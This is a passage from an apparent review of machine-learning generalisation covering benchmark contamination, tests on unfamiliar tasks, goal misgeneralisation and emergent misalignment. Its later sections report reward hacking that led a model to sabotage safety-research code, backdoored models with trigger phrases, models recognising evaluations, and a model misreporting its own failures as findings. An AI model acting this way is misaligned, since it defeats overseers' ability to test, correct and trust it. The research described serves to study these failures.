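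According to the compression account, among networks with the same training error, those that compress to smaller files will predict unseen data better. This is hard to refute, because a network that compresses poorly with one method might compress well with another. The prediction would be easier to test if researchers fixed the method in advance and then changed the network's compressibility directly, just as Göring and colleagues directly changed a network's internal groups.

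Litman and Guo's theory makes predictions about a single training run. A researcher could add known errors to some labels, calculate how much of this noise should reach the test predictions, and compare that with how much does. If their rule for skipping noisy updates consistently reduced test error without changing the fit to the training data, that would show that the algorithm matters, but not that it is the main reason large networks generalise. Mingard and colleagues distinguish why such networks generalise at all from why some generalise better than others, and gradient descent could matter much more for the second question than for the first.

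## Language models whose training data contain the tests (2020–2026)

Image networks usually train on the same examples many times, but large language models train on most of their text only about once, which makes their generalisation gap look small.

If the developers have shuffled the text and removed duplicates, each training step uses a batch of text that is new to the model. The step measures the model's loss on this batch before adjusting the weights, so the loss is an unbiased estimate of the model's current true loss on the source distribution D, here the mixture of web pages, books and code that the developers collected. The training loss that developers record is an average of these estimates, and it stays close to the loss on held-out text from the same mixture. The finished model's loss is lower on its training text than on held-out text only by as much as training once on a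 passage reduces the loss on that passage.

However, a small gap on the mixture is not evidence that a benchmark score is accurate. A web crawl can include the benchmark's own questions and answers, which is called contamination, and the score on those questions then partly measures memory. Holding out a random part of the crawl would not expose this, because copies of the same question would be in both parts, like the images of one patient in the tissue study that Kapoor and Narayanan criticised.

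Developers have known about the problem since at least 2020, when Brown and colleagues checked how far GPT-3's training text overlapped with its tests. According to Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, they noted how hard it was to work out how much such overlaps affected scores. Outsiders usually cannot look for overlaps, because few developers publish their training data. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) searched the public training data of the model OLMo 2 for the 500 competition problems in the benchmark MATH-500. Of the 219 problems long enough to supply a 25-word passage from the middle, 77 had that passage in the training data. With 15-word passages, 183 of 346 problems had a match, and the matching passages typically occurred three times. Most of the copies were in data collected for mathematics, not in general web text. A developer who collects extra mathematical data to improve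 a model can therefore collect several copies of the test problems with it.

### How much models memorise

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues found that language models memorise more when they are larger, when a passage occurs more often in training and when the prompt includes more of the surrounding text. Researchers still disagree about whether a single occurrence in training is ever enough for a model to memorise a passage word for word.

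In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a benchmark's test set to training data to measure the effect on scores. They trained models with 34 to 344 million weights from scratch on ordinary text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 problems with written solutions. With 10 copies or fewer, the models solved almost none of the problems, about the same as models trained on clean data. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum.

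For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text. They would make up about 0.0014% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, so the threshold may be higher than 100 for commercial models. However, larger models in these experiments gained more from the same number of copies, which would tend to lower the threshold.

The gains came entirely from reciting memorised text. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed only the wording or only the numbers in the problems, accuracy was at most 0.04%, even for models trained on 316 copies of the originals.

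The loss on the reference solutions changed with far fewer copies of the test in the training data than accuracy did. Schaeffer and colleagues extrapolated how far this loss would fall with unlimited computing power. Without contamination it levelled off at 3.594, which corresponds to a probability of about 2.7% for each correct token. With 316 copies it levelled off at 0.035, or a probability of 97%. A single copy brought the loss of almost every model below 3.594, the limit without contamination, but did not visibly improve accuracy. The extrapolation relies on five small models.

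Long solutions are harder to recite than short ones because one wrong token can end the recitation. If each token has a 99.4% chance of matching the memorised text, a 100-token solution comes out intact 55% of the time and a 400-token solution only 9% of the time. The measurements roughly followed this pattern. With 316 copies, choosing each token more randomly cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

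Models can also forget test solutions they were trained on. Training for longer on fresh text raised the heavily contaminated models' loss on the test solutions, although it lowered the loss of clean models. Similarly, after further training on MATH's separate training problems, models that had already been trained on more than 10 copies of the test did worse on it, but most of them did better on versions of the problems with new numbers.

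Singh's experiment measured a different kind of leak, using larger models. Each of 2,048 small programming tasks showed a meaningless key and four possible values, and only a made-up record stated which value belonged to the key. Without the record, a model could only guess, with a 25% chance of being right. For each model and type of task, Singh trained two add-ons (small sets of extra weights), one on the records for half the tasks and the other on the rest. Every task therefore had a score with the leak and a score without it, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not affect the comparison.

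| Model and type of task | Without leak (%) | With leak (%) | Gain (points) | Gain on reworded tasks | Gain on restructured tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.83 | 28.05 | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65 | 31.85 | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.01 | 35.67 | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98 | 29.24 | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

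These gains persisted when the tasks were reworded, while those found by Schaeffer and colleagues disappeared, probably because different things leaked. Singh's models learned a fact, and a reworded task still contains the key that the fact is about. The models of Schaeffer and colleagues learned strings of text and were too small to do the mathematics. A real leak could involve either facts or strings of text.

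The sizes of Singh's gains are not a guide to the effect of a typical leak. Training repeated each record 32 times in each of two formats, which tends to increase the effect, but Singh then ran the add-ons at 28% to 44% of full strength, which tends to reduce it.

### Tuning towards a test

A developer can also raise a benchmark score without training a model on the benchmark's questions, for example by training it on thousands of similar questions or on the answer format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), by researchers at GAIR and Xinxu AI, calls this "benchmaxxing" and reserves "benchleaking" for training on the test items. Both differ from the adaptive overfitting described earlier, in which researchers use test scores to choose between models.

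A model tuned on a million school arithmetic problems may get better at new problems of the same kind. Its score is then an accurate measure of that skill, but not of mathematical reasoning in general. If test items leaked into the training data, the score can misstate the model's ability even on new problems of the same kind.

### Three ways to detect contamination, and their errors

One way to check whether a model's score is inflated by having seen the test is to write new questions of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new set, GSM1k, and several families of models did worse at almost every size. The best models of the time showed little or no drop.

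A drop in score can be a false positive for memorisation if the new problems are harder, as happened when Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet. Zhang, Da and colleagues also found that models more likely to generate GSM8K's own text tended to have larger drops, which harder questions alone would not explain. The method can also give a false negative, because a model that has memorised the original test but could solve every problem anyway loses nothing on a fresh copy.

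A second method gives a model the first part of a test question and checks whether it can write the rest. Anand tested the method's reliability on seven open models. The main problem was that many questions end predictably. In 36% of MATH-500 problems, eight words or fewer remain after the first 60% of the text. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came close to the original wording in 31.5% of those problems, compared with 5.5% of problems with at least 25 words remaining.

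To measure false positives, Anand used contest problems from 2026, which could not have been in any of the models' training data. Given the first 80% of a problem, the models reproduced the rest exactly in 6.2% of cases, often because only a stock request such as "Find m+n" was left. They never did so when given 60% or less. Anand suggests discounting any completion that models from other families also get nearly right. After this discount, 11.4% of MATH-500 problems still counted as reproduced for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 5.8% for the smaller model in the same family, and at most 1.6% for the other five models.

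False negatives are harder to measure. Wu and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 60% of each problem, completed 54.6% of MATH-500 word for word. In Anand's test, a model that another developer built by further training Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 2.6%. The later training may have removed the ability to recite the problems while leaving some of the benefit of having seen them. Anand considers the result consistent with a false negative but not proof of one.

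The third method is to change familiar tasks slightly and see whether scores fall. As with a fresh copy, scores may fall because the altered task is harder. The method can also miss contamination, as the two experiments with planted leaks show. Rewording the questions would have exposed the leak in the models of Schaeffer and colleagues at once, but Singh's models kept their advantage on reworded questions.

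### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of programming ability from 2024. Its 500 tasks come from bugs that people had already fixed in 12 public Python projects. A model receives the description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created the Verified version, stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same.

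OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first being that many of the tests were faulty. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required a particular function name that the task description did not mention, and others checked for features it did not request.

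That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model without inside knowledge failed them all, it could score at most about 84%, only about 3 percentage points above the best score at the time, 80.9%.

The second reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not specify, but the model's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added such a parameter around that version. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or details of the task text word for word. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

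OpenAI did not state how many tasks the models could recall, so it is unclear how far contamination raised their scores. A model could also have learned a fix from the project's public code without reading the benchmark. This would affect the score in the same way, so removing the benchmark's files from the training data would not be enough to prevent contamination.

The two faults also made each other worse. When a test requires a detail that the task doesn't state, remembering the original fix is almost the only way to pass, so memory helped more on the faulty tasks than on the sound ones.

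OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Since only about 70% of the tasks were sound, the top-scoring model must have passed some broken ones. It could have done so without having memorised solutions, because some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass.

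### Four base models and 20 benchmarks

The strongest direct evidence of leaked tests came in November 2026 from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a study of four base models. Base models are language models that have had the main training on text but not the later training that turns them into assistants, and researchers often build on them.

Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and was allowed to keep writing after its answer. A base model normally continues in the same format and invents more questions, but some of these models reproduced other questions from the same test set. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, answered one problem from the programming test HumanEval, then produced the next four in order, with their reference solutions and a misspelling from the original.

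The researchers counted a test item as leaked only if the full question, any options and the reference answer all matched, ignoring spacing and capital letters. The table gives percentages for some of the 20 benchmarks, then the average scores on all of them.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval items leaked (programming) | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
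| OpenBookQA items leaked (elementary science) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K items leaked (arithmetic) | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA items leaked (graduate science) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |
| MATH-500 items leaked (mathematics) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average score, leaked items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

ERNIE had the highest average score but came last when the researchers marked every leaked item wrong. DeepSeek and Hy3 lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points, so a base model can do well on these benchmarks without reproducing them from memory. Over a third of that small loss came from WinoGrande, which consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences. A model that has read one sentence in a pair can write the other, and the researchers do not regard those matches as evidence of a leak.

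Marking leaked items wrong is a harsh penalty, because a model might have solved many of them anyway. A milder correction, which can be calculated from the published figures, is to exclude those items. ERNIE scored about 87% on the GSM8K problems that did not leak, compared with 91% on the whole test. Its average over all 20 benchmarks falls only to about 84 with leaked items excluded, and it stays in first place.

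This milder figure probably understates the effect of leakage, because the probe finds only items that a model recites exactly and may miss others that leaked. On HumanEval+, which reuses HumanEval's problems with different reference solutions, ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the problem texts, but only 6.1% counted as leaked. Without the benefit of leaked items, ERNIE's average would be somewhere between 69 and 84, and it can't be determined more exactly from these data.

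GPQA provides the clearest sign that the leak raised a score. ERNIE got about 76% of the leaked questions right and about 50% of the others, although the leaked ones may have been easier. The other three models scored between 47.5% and 50.9% on the whole test, so ERNIE's lead came entirely from questions it could recite.

The researchers also tested two finished models on MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code of each of 89 programming tasks from DeepSWE. The DeepSWE tasks involve adding new features to existing software, and *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* lists the benchmark as one of the candidates to replace SWE-bench. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

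The researchers suggest that models overfit to familiar tasks. But harder tasks would also lower both scores by similar amounts, and the comparison includes no programmers or models known to be unfamiliar with the original tasks. The drops in score are therefore weaker evidence than the models' recitation of test questions.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives models tasks to carry out on a computer and grades them with hidden tests. While working on 63 of these tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro wrote out rules found only in the hidden tests in nine cases, and the earlier Kimi-K3 did so in one. When the models were asked to list their instructions, the newer one included such rules for 34 of 66 tasks and the older one for 6. For a task that asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, the newer model listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. Some of these rules could be inferred from general knowledge,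 and an automatic judge did the counting. But earlier in November the company R40 Research had reported that when it edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, the model kept following the original rule.

The title's claim that leaks are accelerating has less support. Only the Kimi comparison follows one developer's models over time, and each of the four base models comes from a different company.

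### Private, dated and generated tests

OpenAI's answer to contamination is to have experts write new tests in private. This keeps the tests from accidentally leaking into training data through the web, but it also prevents outside checks. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because it had the tasks and their tests, which outsiders don't have for a private benchmark.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found no reliable difference in saturation between benchmarks with public test data and those with private test data. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models. Of the 60 language benchmarks they studied, 29 were highly saturated. A benchmark's age and the size of its test set predicted saturation most consistently.

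This is weak evidence against private tests, because only four of the 60 were private. Saturation is also different from contamination. The top models may have similar scores because they have all mastered the task, and keeping the questions secret would not prevent that.

The count of 29 also depends on how the researchers measured saturation. Their index is

exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference,

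and values of 0.7 or more count as high. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they calculated the standard error as if a test with n questions had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88% on 10,000 questions. The index is then 0.82, which counts as highly saturated. With the usual standard error it would be practically zero, because a difference of 2 points on so many questions is far too large to be chance. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full n, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category.

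Dated tests use questions written after a model's training data ends, so the model is much less likely to have seen them. Projects such as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench keep adding new questions. The questions are safe only until the next model's training data is collected, and there are often few of them. The 2026 contest that Anand used had 30 problems, so a score of 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. New questions can also resemble old ones. Several of the contest's 2025 problems were similar to problems already online.

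New test questions can be generated automatically and cheaply. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) produced 1,854 multiple-choice questions from five textbooks for $515, or about 28 cents each. One language model writes a chain of reasoning based on a chapter, then builds a question that the chain answers. A second model checks both. Experts found wrong answers in 3 of 100 randomly chosen machine-learning questions and in none of 102 finance questions.

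To look for contamination, Islam and colleagues hid one of the wrong options and asked three leading models to guess it. The models succeeded much less often than on older benchmarks. Checking the questions took the most effort, with the experts spending 118 hours on a small share of them. The two models that wrote and checked the questions were also among those tested, which might have given them an advantage over the others. If the questions leak, researchers can generate a new set.

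None of these tests would stop a developer from training a model on similar questions. To address this, Hardt proposes giving every model the same training on such questions before comparing them, but that would not remove answers a model has already memorised.

A developer can also try to keep tests out of the training data. OpenAI recommends that people who publish benchmarks protect the files with passwords or include a "canary string", a unique piece of text that lets developers find the files and filter them out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls for developers to report what they removed and to publish scores adjusted for leaks. Such a report is only as useful as the search behind it. Olmo 3's developers removed benchmark questions from the later stages of training but not from the first and largest stage. A search for exact matches also misses paraphrases and translations, and Singh's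 results suggest that a model can still benefit from test questions that have been reworded.

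## Ability and behaviour on tasks unlike the training data (2022–2026)

Questions with no known answer can test a language model without the risk that leaked answers inflate its score. How well models do on such questions has been in dispute since 2025. High scores on familiar tasks have two possible explanations. Developers may have collected so much text, and so many practice problems, that almost every task now resembles something in the training data. The error in use, L_D′, is then low because the source distribution D has grown to include most of the target distribution D′. Alternatively, training on such varied material may produce methods that also work where D contains nothing similar. Only unfamiliar tasks can distinguish between these explanations.

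### The sceptical case in 2025

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever* that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". Ojha, in *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, recounts Sutskever's comparison of models to a student who has memorised every trick for programming contests but lacks the flexibility of a more gifted classmate. A model like this can excel on hard coding tests and still add a second bug while fixing a simple one. In the interview, released on 25 November 2025 according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever also predicted that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what models can do.

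In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The models had to transform short strings of letters, for example by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and write out the steps. They were nearly always right on combinations of operations that appeared in the training data and nearly always wrong on new combinations of the same operations. But training on only a few combinations does little to make a model learn to combine operations in general, so the result may not carry over to models trained on trillions of words.

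In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from peg to peg without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Beyond a certain number of discs, accuracy fell to zero. One model made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but made a mistake within about five moves in a river-crossing puzzle, perhaps because large versions of that puzzle are rare online.

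The collapse is weaker evidence than it looks. Moving a stack of n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so ten discs take 1,023. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish ten discs on 36% of attempts and twelve discs on fewer than 2%, even if it used the correct method. Critics also found that some of the river puzzles had no solution and that long answers hit length limits. All these results concern models from 2025 or earlier, and later models have done much better on unfamiliar tasks.

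### New games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come with no instructions. A player has to find out by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve every game. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, announced it on 25 March 2026. Some of the games are not public, so a model is unlikely to have seen their solutions.

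*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that no leading model reached 1% at the launch. The September scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November scores come from two reviews by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

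| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup (%) | Adapted setup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | – |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

The setup, or harness, is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves OpenAI's hidden record of the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it. In the adapted setup it scored at least 96.7%, even with the reasoning setting at "none". Most of the shortfall therefore came from information the model lost between moves.

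The adapted score partly reflects the model's own ability, although The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes it to the software. Keeping a record of past reasoning gives a model no information about any particular game, and the people ARC Prize tested could also remember their earlier moves. ARC Prize also reports the standard score because it thinks a general intelligence should manage with its own notes, and because a common interface allows a fair comparison between companies. On that interface, the score has risen from 0.5% to 79% since March.

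Other setups depend much more on the games themselves. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, describes an agent running GPT-5.6 that won all 183 levels of the 25 public games. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 using manuals that the GPT-5.6 agent had written. Gemini's score measures how well a model follows a guide to games that another model has already solved, and the manuals would not help with a new game. In Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a software company used its own setup to raise Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. Such a score measures the model and its software together, and if engineers tune the software on the games they report, it is partly a training score.

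The result on unpublished games is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra had not memorised the answers. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who finished it. With the adapted setup, the model used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels. It worked out the rules of a game and wrote them down in its own compact notation.

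But every game has the same format, fixed rules and a definite goal, which ARC Prize notes leaves out much of the complexity of the real world. Developers also had the public games for more than five months before September, so they could train models on similar material. The scores therefore show that models can learn new rules in games whose general form may have been familiar. The test also doesn't address part of Sutskever's complaint, because it counts a model's actions inside a game but not the enormous amount of training beforehand.

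### Open problems in mathematics

A model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody had found. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 372 results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts full solutions at 63% of the results and solutions to special cases at another 27%. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that almost all the results came from one AI agent working from one prompt.

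In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on 20 November with the company's internal Claude models.

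The counts do not support the deflationary explanation that the AI results come from computers being good at searching for counterexamples, one of which can settle a famous conjecture. Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results are counterexamples. Among the 300 most discussed problems, djbinder found that they made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

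It is harder to say how new the methods are. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own published techniques in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", though it had not been used on those problems before. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately, seems more original. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, is quoted in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) as finding in it a "completely new bizarre code" unlike the ones earlier researchers had used.

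People also do much of their mathematics by recombining known techniques, as Sauer remarks, so it would be odd to count this as mere familiarity when a model does it. These proofs rule out the strong sceptical view that models succeed only on problems close to ones already solved.

The 372 results cover 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed, and the full solutions cover about 6%. These results are not evidence of equal ability elsewhere, because a list of solved problems leaves out the failures and can't be used to estimate how a model would do on the next problem. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treats such results as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions.

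Mathematics also has the unusual advantage that a program such as Lean can check a finished proof. If an approach works 1% of the time, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success, which a checker can then identify. Without a way to identify the successful attempt, the same 1% success rate would be useless. Developers can also use automatic checking to generate as much training practice as their resources allow, which they can't do for tasks that only a person can judge.

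### Test scores and real work

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. The first round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the output by the standards they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Every output would have needed revision or been rejected.

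The models mostly made errors of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic despite having many examples of Epoch's house style. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

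In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the assessment with six models. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

A model can meet 65% of a task's requirements on average and still rarely complete the whole task. If a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one independently, it will meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 90% each, it will meet all ten about 35% of the time, and at 95%, about 60%. Real requirements are not independent, but the calculation suggests why a model can improve for a long time before anyone accepts its work unrevised, and why the share of work accepted can then rise quickly.

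Epoch's task set is a selective sample from one organisation. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first try. Removing such tasks helps show what models still cannot do, but the average then understates how much of Epoch's work they can do. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 freelance projects. The best agent of late 2025 completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard, and Mowshowitz singles out Fable 5.2's large gain on the index as important. Mowshowitz also quotes Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.2 controls robots much better than its predecessors did, even on tasks it never explicitly trained on.

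METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, asked maintainers of the software used in SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, to review solutions by models from 2024 and 2025. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. The tests check whether the code works, but maintainers also care about its quality and whether it suits the rest of the project. Models have improved a great deal since, so the figure of one half is out of date, but automatic tests still have this limitation.

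Sampling bias affected METR's attempts to measure how AI changes developers' productivity. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random half, and took 19% longer when they could use it. In a follow-up that METR described in February 2026, developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers did not submit tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. Random assignment could not correct for this because it applied only to the developers and tasks in the trial.

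Benchmark designers tend to pick tasks that a program can grade and that come with all the necessary information. Many tasks in real jobs are not like this. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes the model as close to expert level on most intellectual work done on a computer, with remaining gaps that are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe. Mowshowitz similarly describes GPT-6.2 Astra as solving extremely hard problems but often misjudging what the user wanted.

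### Skill that transfers with the wrong goal

Whether a model does what a user wanted depends on its behaviour as well as its ability. Developers train models to act well in a limited set of situations, and many rules of conduct can fit that set, just as many models can fit the same labels. In a new situation, a model may therefore remain skilled but follow a rule that nobody intended.

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on thousands of generated levels, rewarding them for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right. They tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to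 the end of the level.

The reward was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every training level. Nothing in the training data favoured the intended rule, and more levels of the same kind would not have helped. Image models that use a background to recognise a bird have the same problem, but here the agent stays competent and uses its skill to pursue a different goal.

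The failure became much less common when Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in as few as 2% of the training levels. An agent that always runs right and misses the coin in half of those levels would lose only 1% of the possible reward, but the loss is consistent, so it can still affect training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, made better use of rare levels by training more often on those where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible reward. Like worst-group training, this works only if the informative cases occur or a program can generate them.

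Language models can fail in the same way. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues gave the model Gopher examples of sums with two unknown quantities, in which it asked the user for each value before answering. When a new sum had no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question, such as what the number 6 was. The examples were consistent both with asking only for missing values and with always asking a question before answering.

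### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

The CoinRun agents learned a rule that was too specific, but fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished language model further on a small dataset, can lead a model to learn a rule that is too broad. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. Some of the model's answers to questions unrelated to programming then included harmful advice or the claim that AI should enslave people.

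Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and asked it eight questions they had selected. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful aims or values, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The effect also depended on what the training data implied about the assistant. It did not appear in a model fine-tuned on secure code, or in one fine-tuned on the same insecure code where the user asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class on security.

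Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Up to 40% of their models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in more realistic training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases.

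In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for patterns of internal activity that changed when a model was fine-tuned on flawed code. One pattern was normally active on text from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a model's answers misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment. On this account, the model had learned to produce many kinds of character from its original training text, and the flawed code made one of the bad ones more likely. Fine-tuning on only a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour.

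The other explanation concerns why the change spreads beyond code. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, but they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. When they removed the penalty, the model drifted back towards the general change, which fitted the training data better for a given change in the weights. Among the changes that fit the data, training tends to find one that requires a small change in the weights, and "behave badly" requires a smaller change than "behave badly only about medicine". This kind of inductive bias may also help large networks predict well. Neither explanation lets researchers predict which datasets will have broad effects.

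Safety training can also improve behaviour only in situations like those it covers. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating model ordinary safety training, using chat-like requests. It then behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. Safety training on more varied situations worked better, as did telling the model during the original training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks. With that instruction, the model still cheated, but, as with the students' insecure code, this no longer led to other kinds of misconduct.

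### Tests that a model can tell from real use

Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote flawed code only when the request contained a particular trigger phrase. Its answers to their questions were often misaligned when the trigger was present, but fewer than one in 1,000 were misaligned without it. A tester who did not know the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong, even after asking many questions.

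Anything that differs between tests and real use can work like such a trigger. Test situations are often tidier than real ones, or make misbehaviour unusually easy. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 records of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. The best model had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

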